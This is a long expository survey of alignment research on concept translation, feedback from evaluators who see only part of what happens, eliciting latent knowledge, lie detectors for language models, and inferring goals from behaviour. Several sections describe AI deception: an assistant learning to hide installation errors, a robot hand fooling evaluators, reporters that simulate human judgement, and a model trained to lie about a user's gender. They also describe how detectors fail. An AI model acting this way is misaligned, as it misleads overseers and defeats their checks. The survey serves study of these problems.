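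Suppose the vaccine machine has two thermometers, each of which reads "cold" 90% of the time when the vaccines are cold and 20% of the time when they are warm. If the thermometers err independently, the vaccines' state (cold or warm) satisfies mediation. But if both states are equally likely at the start, a single reading removes only about 0.4 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the state, leaving 0.6. The theorem's limit is then 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 bits, which is more than the original uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing.

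If X₁ and X₂ are instead two logs with 50 such readings each, either log is almost certainly enough to tell whether the vaccines are cold, so "cold" becomes a good approximate natural latent. But if frozen boxes give the same readings as chilled ones, even an endless log will not make "frozen" a natural latent. Another commenter under *Natural Latents* sees this as the main remaining difficulty for human values, because people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. If no news of the friend who disappeared ever arrives, the theorem can't guarantee that the friend's welfare has a counterpart in the machine's model. A translation may still exist, but it would need some other justification.

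Small errors in mediation and redundancy cause only small errors in the translation, but small disagreements about the observables can cause large ones. Suppose Alice believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that X₁ and X₂ will show the same random string of 10,000 bits, and that otherwise both will show zero. Bob is certain that both will show zero. Their probabilities differ by only 0.001, but under Alice's model, her latent variable contains an average of about 10 bits that Bob's lacks.

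This matters because one reason to use a machine is that it predicts better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell accept the limitation but say that a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids it. In the discussion under *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, they add that two agents need to agree only about the observables in question. The agents can have learned from different sources and disagree about everything else.

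Wentworth and Lorell tried to prove that whenever a looser, noisy kind of natural latent exists, an ordinary one does too, which would let them apply the theorem more widely, but their proof had a fatal flaw. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with finding a mistake in a supporting result, and proves a version of that result with a different measure of approximation error.

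The theorem does not imply that the things people value are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect that everyday concepts such as cars and trees can be built from natural latents, but they say these concepts are more complicated structures, which they have not yet worked out. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Finding it could be hard, except in special cases such as when a person's features are a linear function of the machine's. One of the two researchers warns that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused".

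### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows for many latent variables at different levels of generality. Demski explains it in a 2025 review, *Condensation*, by comparing latent variables to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total text the clerk fetches.

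Suppose visitors ask about two boxes of vaccines. Answering a question about either box requires the same 10 pages of warehouse records, plus 5 pages about that particular box.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for box 1 | Pages fetched for box 2 | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A complete notebook for each box | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A warehouse notebook and a short one for each box | 15 | 15 | 20 |

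Only the third arrangement is best for every set of questions, and only it treats the warehouse as a separate concept. If the only goal were to compress the data, the first arrangement might be enough. It stores everything in 20 pages, but the clerk has to fetch all of them for any question.

In the mathematical version, the cost of a set of questions is the sum of

H(notebook | more general notebooks)

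over all the notebooks the clerk fetches, where H is the average amount of information in bits. A notebook is more general than another if it has all of the other's tags and at least one more. The cost can never be less than the information in the answers themselves. Eisenstat calls a condensation *perfect* if the two are equal for every set of questions.

Two perfect condensations of the same questions must use corresponding concepts. Each notebook in one can be worked out from the notebook with the same tags in the other, together with all the more general ones. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is a special case. A natural latent is like a notebook tagged with every question.

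One example of the theory uses 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does perfectly on a question about all 36, but badly on questions about a few late points, because it has to fetch all the earlier points too. A model with separate variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' common shape does much better on most sets of questions. It still isn't perfect, because one point isn't enough to determine the exact centre of its cluster. A perfect condensation requires that each latent variable can be worked out from any one of the answers it contributes to, a condition similar to redundancy.

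Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation, even approximately. The theory also doesn't account for the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and it depends on the rather artificial assumption that visitors ask several questions at once. If they always asked one at a time, a complete notebook for each question would be just as good as the third arrangement.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a looser version called almost perfect condensation. It works for an artificial example in which each observation is the sum of rolls of dice with unknown biases, and each die contributes to many observations. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples, but suspects that many ordinary visual scenes won't fit. In a picture of a tree, one latent variable might describe the tree's rough shape and others its branches. The theory requires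 the rough shape to be recoverable without looking at any particular branch, but an observer who can't see a large branch may get the shape wrong.

Sometimes concepts correspond less neatly. Suppose two models describe the same random walk of 100 steps. One records the position at step 50 and then fills in the two halves, while the other starts with step 40. Neither variable has an exact counterpart in the other model, but a few variables from one model can approximately determine a variable in the other. This might be enough for a machine that has to serve a person's goal, as long as it could identify which variables to use.

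### Whether trained networks share concepts

Even if no theorem guarantees a translation, people and machines might still develop similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. Babies must therefore divide the world much as the adults who teach them do. Researchers have also found many features inside neural networks that people can interpret.

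In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it, networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they get larger, even if some learn from images and others from text. This suggests they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

To test this, researchers check whether two networks treat the same items as similar. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) mainly uses a nearest-neighbour measure. For example, one could take 1,000 pictures, find the ten that each network places closest to a given picture, and count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated networks would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance.

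*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence, including with the human brain, "overwhelming". But it finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards, and different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) helps explain why the results differ. As models of images and text get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as related, both among close neighbours and across the whole dataset. The convergence is much weaker if the measure also requires the distances between items to match closely.

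Some of the similarity may come from the networks' training data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) examined four language models. Concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of them, but synonyms clustered in only one. This pattern would be expected if most of the models had learned which words tend to appear together in text, so it is weaker evidence that they share the underlying concepts.

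Networks can also represent a problem similarly but reason about it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes part of the similarity to models spreading their attention widely on hard problems. The representations also contained task-relevant information that the models did not use.

There is less evidence about the models that agents plan with, because most studies have looked at how networks represent images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* notes that researchers have hardly tested models that predict the effects of actions. Most studies also average similarity over a whole dataset. If one parcel in 1,000 is broken, two networks could get a high score by agreeing closely about the other 999, even if only one of them distinguished the broken parcel from the rest.

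## Feedback from people who misjudge what the agent did

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They showed people pairs of short videos and asked which came closer to the goal. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, and evaluators mistook this for a grasp. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

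Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and developers now use versions of it to train language models such as ChatGPT. A program finds the reward function that best explains people's choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. This works well when people can see what happened. For example, about 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The people judging the robot hand also knew what they wanted, but they were wrong about what the hand had done, so the reward function gave hovering the same value as grasping.

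### Hidden failures and needless displays

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what an agent learns when evaluators see only part of what it does. After an observation o, an evaluator gives a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events s that might have produced it. The observation then looks as good as the average of those events,

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

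where G(s) is what the events are really worth to the evaluator. Given two observations, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

σ(β × [V(o) − V(o′)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. If β is 1 and the first observation looks better by 2, the evaluator picks it 88% of the time.

The standard training method assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given enough of the evaluator's choices, the method assigns each sequence of events the value V of the observation that sequence produces, so the agent learns to make events look good.

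For any policy, let J be the average true value of its results and J_obs their average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which people overestimate the results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

If the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the policy that is best, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. It therefore makes people overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues call overestimating more *deceptive inflation*, and underestimating less at the expense of true value *overjustification*. Their theorem states that at least one of them must occur, provided that the same events always look the same. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

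In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6 and failure −4. The assistant can also hide error messages, which lowers the value of either outcome by 1 because later problems become harder to trace. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant hides errors, and the evaluator assumes that it hid nothing. If the log is empty, the assistant may have skipped the installation, which is worth 0, or hidden a failure, which is worth −5. The table shows how each action looks to a trusting evaluator, who gives hidden failure a probability of 0.2, and to a suspicious one, who gives it 0.9.

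| Action | True value | Apparent value to a trusting evaluator | Apparent value to a suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 | −4.5 |

The assistant learns to hide errors unless the evaluator's probability of a hidden failure is above 0.8.

In a second example, the evaluator's suspicion causes trouble because the log is normally empty after a success. A successful installation is worth 6, or 5 if the assistant also prints a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has only a 0.5 chance of meaning success, and otherwise means that the assistant did nothing, they value a quiet installation at 3, so the assistant learns to print the report. If the evaluator instead thinks the chance is 0.9, they value a quiet installation at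 5.4, but they also give 5.4 to skipping the installation, which leaves the same empty log. Skipping even looks better than installing if installations sometimes fail with a visible error.

Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both examples. The agents switched behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted, with four exceptions, all in the second example.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

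If the training program has information about what evaluators believe, it can treat their feedback as a judgement of the events they thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated evaluator in four settings where the standard method had failed. The agent found the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

In the fourth case, the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant hides errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the value of success with hidden errors and the value of success without them. A reward function that gives a very high value to success with hidden errors can therefore fit every choice.

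People don't normally assign probabilities to complete sequences of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe an outcome by its *features*, the things about it that matter to the evaluator. Each feature i has a value r_i, an actual strength λ_i in the outcome and a strength ε_i that the evaluator believes it has. The outcome's true value and the evaluator's rating are

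true value = Σ λ_i × r_i

rating = Σ ε_i × r_i.

When the robot hand hovered in front of the ball, the feature "ball grasped" had an actual strength of 0, but the evaluator believed it was 1. A good rating was therefore evidence that the evaluator valued grasping. The program has to know or assume something about people's beliefs to infer their values from feedback, just as it would with any other behavior.

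### Dust under the rug

Suppose a person cares about two features of a room. A clean floor is worth 5 and dust under the rug is worth −8. The person never looks under the rug and always believes there is no dust there.

| What the robot did | Actual features (clean floor, hidden dust) | Believed features (clean floor, hidden dust) | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
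| Vacuumed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swept dust under the rug | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −3 | 5 |

The standard method assumes that the person knew about the dust. Because the two clean floors got the same rating, it assigns hidden dust a value of 0. The robot then sweeps if sweeping takes less electricity than vacuuming.

A program that knows the person's beliefs avoids this false conclusion, but it can't find the right value either. If c is the value of a clean floor and d the value of hidden dust, both ratings give the same equation,

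1 × c + 0 × d = 5.

This determines c but doesn't constrain d, and a thousand more ratings would only give the same equation. The value of d could be −8, 0 or even +3, and if it is +3, the robot should hide dust on purpose.

In general, feedback can't rule out a change to the feature values that cancels out in everything the person believes. Lang and Forré prove that the remaining ambiguity is the effect of such changes on the value of actual outcomes. For example, not knowing d would do no harm if no robot could ever put dust under the rug.

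The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the person sometimes believes occurred. If the person lifts the rug once, finds dust and gives a rating of −3, the program has a second equation, c + d = −3, and can calculate that d is −8. The belief doesn't have to be true. If the person mistook a toy under the rug for a heap of dust, the rating would be just as informative, provided the program had a correct model of what they believed.

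If a person has the same vague suspicion of hidden dust about every clean floor, the agent can't tell from their ratings whether they mind dust. A person who believes that every clean floor comes with 0.1 units of hidden dust rates it 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. Someone who valued a clean floor at 4.2 and didn't mind dust would give the same rating.

Lang and Forré give a similar example in which an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in some code. Showing the evaluator other code with a flaw they do notice is enough to determine how much they mind flaws, even if they never find the first one.

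Prior knowledge of the person's values can also remove ambiguity. In a simple version of the robot-hand problem, a hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid, and the evaluator can't judge depth. The program starts with the information that only pressing can be valuable. If pressing could have a different value in every arrangement of hand and button, the feedback wouldn't determine all of these values. It does determine them all when the program also has the information that the person doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or mirrored.

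### When nobody can list the person's features

A real evaluator's features are latent variables that nobody has written down, so the pointers problem arises here too. Lang and Forré propose using a richer model in place of the true one. Its features must translate linearly into the evaluator's, meaning that each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the model's. The same translation has to work for both the features' actual strengths and the strengths the evaluator believes they have.

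Suppose a machine's model has separate features for dust under the left and right halves of the rug. The person's "hidden dust" is the sum of the two, so giving each a value of −8 reproduces the person's values exactly. Nobody has to give the machine this translation. If one exists and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the machine's richer model, any feature values that fit the feedback also give every actual outcome its true value.

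However, a richer model can require more varied feedback. If the person has only found dust under the left half, their ratings determine the value of dust there but not under the right half. If the agent used the person's own two features instead, the same ratings would be enough to determine all the values.

Lang and Forré propose using the internal state of a large AI model as the richer set of features, since researchers have found that such states represent many human concepts in roughly linear form. The program would run the model on what the evaluator saw and learn a weighted sum of its internal features that matches the ratings. It would then run the model on the full record of what happened and apply the same weights to the resulting internal state.

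This is most plausible if the evaluator lacked information, because the model would lack it too. If the evaluator overlooked something in plain view, such as the flaw in the code, the model must also overlook it. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They haven't tested any of this, and they acknowledge that a model can imitate a person's answers without its internal state resembling the person's beliefs.

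### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach is to ask the machine what happened. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A *predictor* takes in camera images and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

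The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so its internal state should contain some trace of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, which reads that state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They consider training the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

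Two different reporters would pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both answer correctly in every simple case, but if a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

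Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 videos and get 10 wrong, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 990. More cameras would reduce these mistakes, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the system can find ways around them.

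The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, whereas the direct translator's answer also depends on hidden facts. One proposed remedy is therefore to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter can defeat this by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the answers a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary, but they carry no information about what happened.

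Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and an *evaluation simulator* as an agent that instead gives the evaluator's best guess. If evaluators make mistakes in training, and an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second result applies to any training method that doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well in training.

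The second theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. In practice, training is more likely to produce some agents than others, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors, though not all. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine an agent's internal state. Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the problem of translating between the agent's model and theirs.

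### Tests on language models

Harris and colleagues tried telling a model how reliable its evaluator is. Their model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, and accepting one earned s points, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The model also saw a label indicating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, they gave it a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

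The model trained with labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. The method worked well in six of nine runs and failed in the other three. The task also favored the method, since telling the truth was rewarded more than agreeing in half of the training range. In a second experiment, articles on political topics scored 64.8% for even-handedness after training with labels and 49.8% after training without them. The original model, which had never seen the biased training data, scored 82%.

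Other researchers try to extract facts from models that already conceal them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often give false answers about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly. The models were more truthful after seeing examples of truthful answers, after being trained to be honest about unrelated subjects, or when continuing a plain text instead of replying as a chatbot, though no method removed every false answer. They were also good at classifying their own answers as true or false, almost matching an uncensored model.

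*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) had one model try to discover what another was hiding. The auditing model succeeded more often when it had information from tools that read the other model's internal state. The same tools gave no benefit when applied to that model as it was before it learned the secret, so the useful information came from the secret-keeping model.

In both studies, people knew the hidden facts and could check the answers. The studies therefore show that a model's knowledge can survive training to conceal it, but they can't show whether the same methods would work for facts that no person can check.

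A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, trained to separate true statements from false ones. A probe might learn to detect truth or only what people expect to hear, the same ambiguity as between the two reporters. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as logic, worked well on others, such as facts about fiction. But when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, the probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test assumes that the model still believed its first answer, but the user might have persuaded it.

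In another test, the user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because they went against the request. A probe that tracked only truth would have scored close to 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectations close to 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them. A probe could therefore find the information, but developers would need examples of each kind of lie in advance.

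Role-play causes similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and reports role-play failures and spurious correlations.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made the broadest comparison. They tested four lie detectors on 31 models instructed to lie, and all four tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to hide something without being told to. One of these treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning, which the user wouldn't normally see, showed that it was lying.

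Three of the detectors relied on internal states or answer probabilities. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on the original models, which were instructed to lie, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on these trained models, where 0.5 is chance. A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score is inflated because Cooney and colleagues had used the same written reasoning to confirm that the models were lying. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

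Better lie detectors may be hard to recognise. To test one, researchers need models they know are lying, but showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that another method has already exposed.

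## What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs and goals

Lie detectors test what a model says about itself. An observer could instead watch what the model does, but different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, if a machine that is supposed to keep vaccines cold leaves its cooler off, that doesn't show whether it needs better data or a different utility function.

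People face the same puzzle with one another. Suppose someone walks to a café that is closed. They may want coffee and believe the café is open, or they may know it is closed and want the walk. An observer can't tell which from the walk alone, but one who knows that the person thinks the café is open can conclude that they want coffee, and vice versa.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, describe a triangle of policy, goal and world model, in which any two can be used to find the third. Planning starts from a model and a goal and finds a policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from a policy and a model and finds the goal. Their work starts from a policy and a goal and finds the model. An observer who has only the policy is missing both the goal and the model.

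Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions, and we can't learn that assumption from behaviour. More observation seems to help. If the walker tries the door handle and looks annoyed, they probably wanted coffee, but this conclusion depends on the same assumption.

### Goals and errors of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy their *planner*. It includes their biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. The observer has to split the person's policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that

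p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner (a mapping from reward functions to behaviour) that produces the person's behaviour. One such planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

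If a person planned perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would determine their reward function up to scale and zero point. Without an assumption about how the person plans, extra environments don't help. The consequences could be severe for a machine that tries to serve the person, because whatever it does, under some reward function its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

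The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three explanations of a person's policy are then very simple:

- The person has no preferences and follows the policy regardless.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do.
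- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for doing exactly what they do.

A short program can build any of these three explanations from the policy, so they are hardly longer than the policy itself. Another short program can compute the policy from any correct explanation, by applying the planner to the reward function, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy.

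A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must also record which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to specify its strength in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the realistic explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture.

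Their other objection to relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner p and a reward function R explain someone's behaviour, so do a planner that does the opposite and the reward function −R. Under the second explanation, the walker hates coffee and systematically fails to avoid it. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so choosing the simpler explanation doesn't distinguish what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

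Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation already.

People still judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine would need some of these assumptions to make similar judgements. Working out an artificial agent's goals is easier if engineers wrote its planning algorithm, as they did for the vaccine machine, because they can read the algorithm instead of inferring it. They can't do this for a network that learned to plan during training.

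### When complete preferences are not enough

A policy reveals only the action an agent picks. A rational agent's complete ranking of everything that could happen may reveal more, but in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, more than one combination of beliefs and goals can fit the same ranking.

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "I walk to the café" or "the café is open". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true,

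U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which probabilities and utilities fit a given ranking. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates the result, and Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets it out in full. If the agent's overall expected utility is zero, the alternatives are

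P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cU(A))

U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

where a is positive and c can be any number that keeps every probability positive. When c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and the utilities change only in scale. Any other c changes both. The ranking stays the same because U/(1 + cU) always increases with U.

The table applies this to someone deciding whether to walk to the café, with c = 0.1 and a = 1.

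| Possibility | Probability, first account | Utility, first account | Probability, second account | Utility, second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, café open | 0.25 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Go, café closed | 0.25 | −6 | 0.1 | −15 |
| Stay, café open | 0.25 | −2 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| Stay, café closed | 0.25 | −2 | 0.2 | −2.5 |

Going has a utility of 2 and staying −2 on the first account, compared with about 1.7 and −2.5 on the second. Both accounts rank going above staying, and they agree about every other comparison between these possibilities and their combinations. But the person in the first account thinks the café is as likely to be closed as open, whereas the person in the second mildly wants coffee, would hate a wasted trip, and thinks the café has a five-in-six chance of being open if they go.

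In the second account, the chance that the café is open is only one half if the person stays at home, even though their choice can't affect whether it is open. Demski, who explains the result geometrically in *probability is real and value is complex*, calls this correlation "definitely weird" but accepts it as a consequence of Jeffrey's theory. An observer could rule out the second account, leaving only the first, by assuming that the person considers the café's opening hours independent of their choice. But the observer would then be assuming part of what they set out to infer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a similar criticism of Savage's theory, that it works only if the modeller already knows which events the agent considers independent of its acts.

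Savage derives a unique set of probabilities from an agent's preferences. He requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that make no sense, such as drinking lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. He also assumes that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. Without that assumption, an observer could double the odds of one state, halve all the utilities in it, and predict the same choices.

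Broome notes that the freedom in Jeffrey's theory also disappears if the agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* proves that preferences between conditional statements, of the form "if A, then B", also determine a unique probability function. All these results concern ideally coherent agents, so they don't solve the problem of unknown planning errors.

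### Inferring mistaken beliefs together with goals

In practice, researchers add assumptions and infer beliefs and goals together. Their usual method is *Bayesian theory of mind*, in which the observer assumes a planner and applies Bayes's rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief).

What an observer infers about people's goals can depend largely on how common the observer assumes false beliefs are. Suppose an observer thinks that 80% of local people want coffee, 20% want a walk, and 30% of each group wrongly believe the café is open. Everyone who wants a walk sets off, while those who want coffee set off only if they believe the café is open. The people who set off are then the 24% of locals (0.8 × 0.3) who want coffee and think they can get it, plus the 20% who want a walk, so the chance that any one of them wants coffee is about 55%. If the observer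 instead assumes that only 5% of each group believe the café is open, that chance falls to about 17%.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) simplifies the calculation by assuming that the agent has perfect knowledge of its environment. Under that assumption, the observer would be certain that the person wanted a walk. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) removes the assumption and infers the agent's goal, its changing beliefs and the hidden state of the world together. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only beliefs that divide a fixed number of equal units of probability among the possible states. The number of possible starting beliefs still grows quickly, from 20 with three units and four states to 92,378 with ten units and ten states.

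Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, compared this kind of inference with human judgment. They asked people to explain an agent's choice of where to eat, without telling them whether it knew which places were open. The model could infer most of the common explanations, for example that the agent wrongly believed a noodle shop was open or preferred one doughnut shop to another. This means the model shares some of people's assumptions, but those assumptions could still be wrong.

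False beliefs are only one kind of mistake. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also allows for agents that confuse their goal with a similar one, don't plan far enough ahead, or carry out an action wrongly. Including each kind of mistake makes the model more realistic but also gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour.

### World models of agents that adapt

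An observer can learn much more from an agent's behaviour if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent is competent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent whose single decision doesn't affect its environment. The observer changes the environment in many ways and tells the agent about each change. If the agent always responds optimally, its choices determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility, except in a few finely balanced environments. A causal model specifies which variables affect which, so it predicts what happens if someone changes one of them.

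Levine explains the method as a search for the points where the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose the vaccine machine has to decide whether to ship a box or throw it away. Shipping a cold box scores 5, shipping a warm one scores −5, and throwing a box away scores 0, so the machine ships when it gives "cold" a probability above 0.5. An observer wants to know how likely the machine thinks a box is to stay cold through a power cut. They tell it that a box was deliberately chilled with probability α and otherwise went through a power cut, and then gradually raise α. If q is the unknown probability, the machine switches when

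α + (1 − α)q = 0.5.

If it starts shipping at α = 0.375, q is 0.2. The observer never has to ask about power cuts directly.

The calculation gives the wrong answer if the observer is wrong about the utility. If shipping a warm box actually scores −20, the machine ships only when the probability that the box is cold is above 0.8, and the same switch means that q is 0.68. The observer can't tell from the switch alone whether the machine has a large penalty for shipping warm boxes or is less confident that boxes are cold.

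Richens and Everitt also allow for imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and some weak causal links may be missing. The result also applies to people. If a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment, and still makes good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the relevant diseases and symptoms.

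The main limitation is the number of tests, because the agent has to cope with changes to every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect that fewer tests would still reveal part of its model.

### World models of agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then raising the alarm, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

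The policy of such an agent determines the probability P of each transition between states, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals up to depth 201, the error is at most 0.05 if the agent always matches the best possible chance of success, 0.07 if δ is 0.5, and 0.16 if δ is 0.9. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have a fairly accurate model if it can sometimes achieve very long goals. For a rare event with a true probability of 0.001, the error limit for a perfect agent is about 0.003. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may not know that the event can happen at all.

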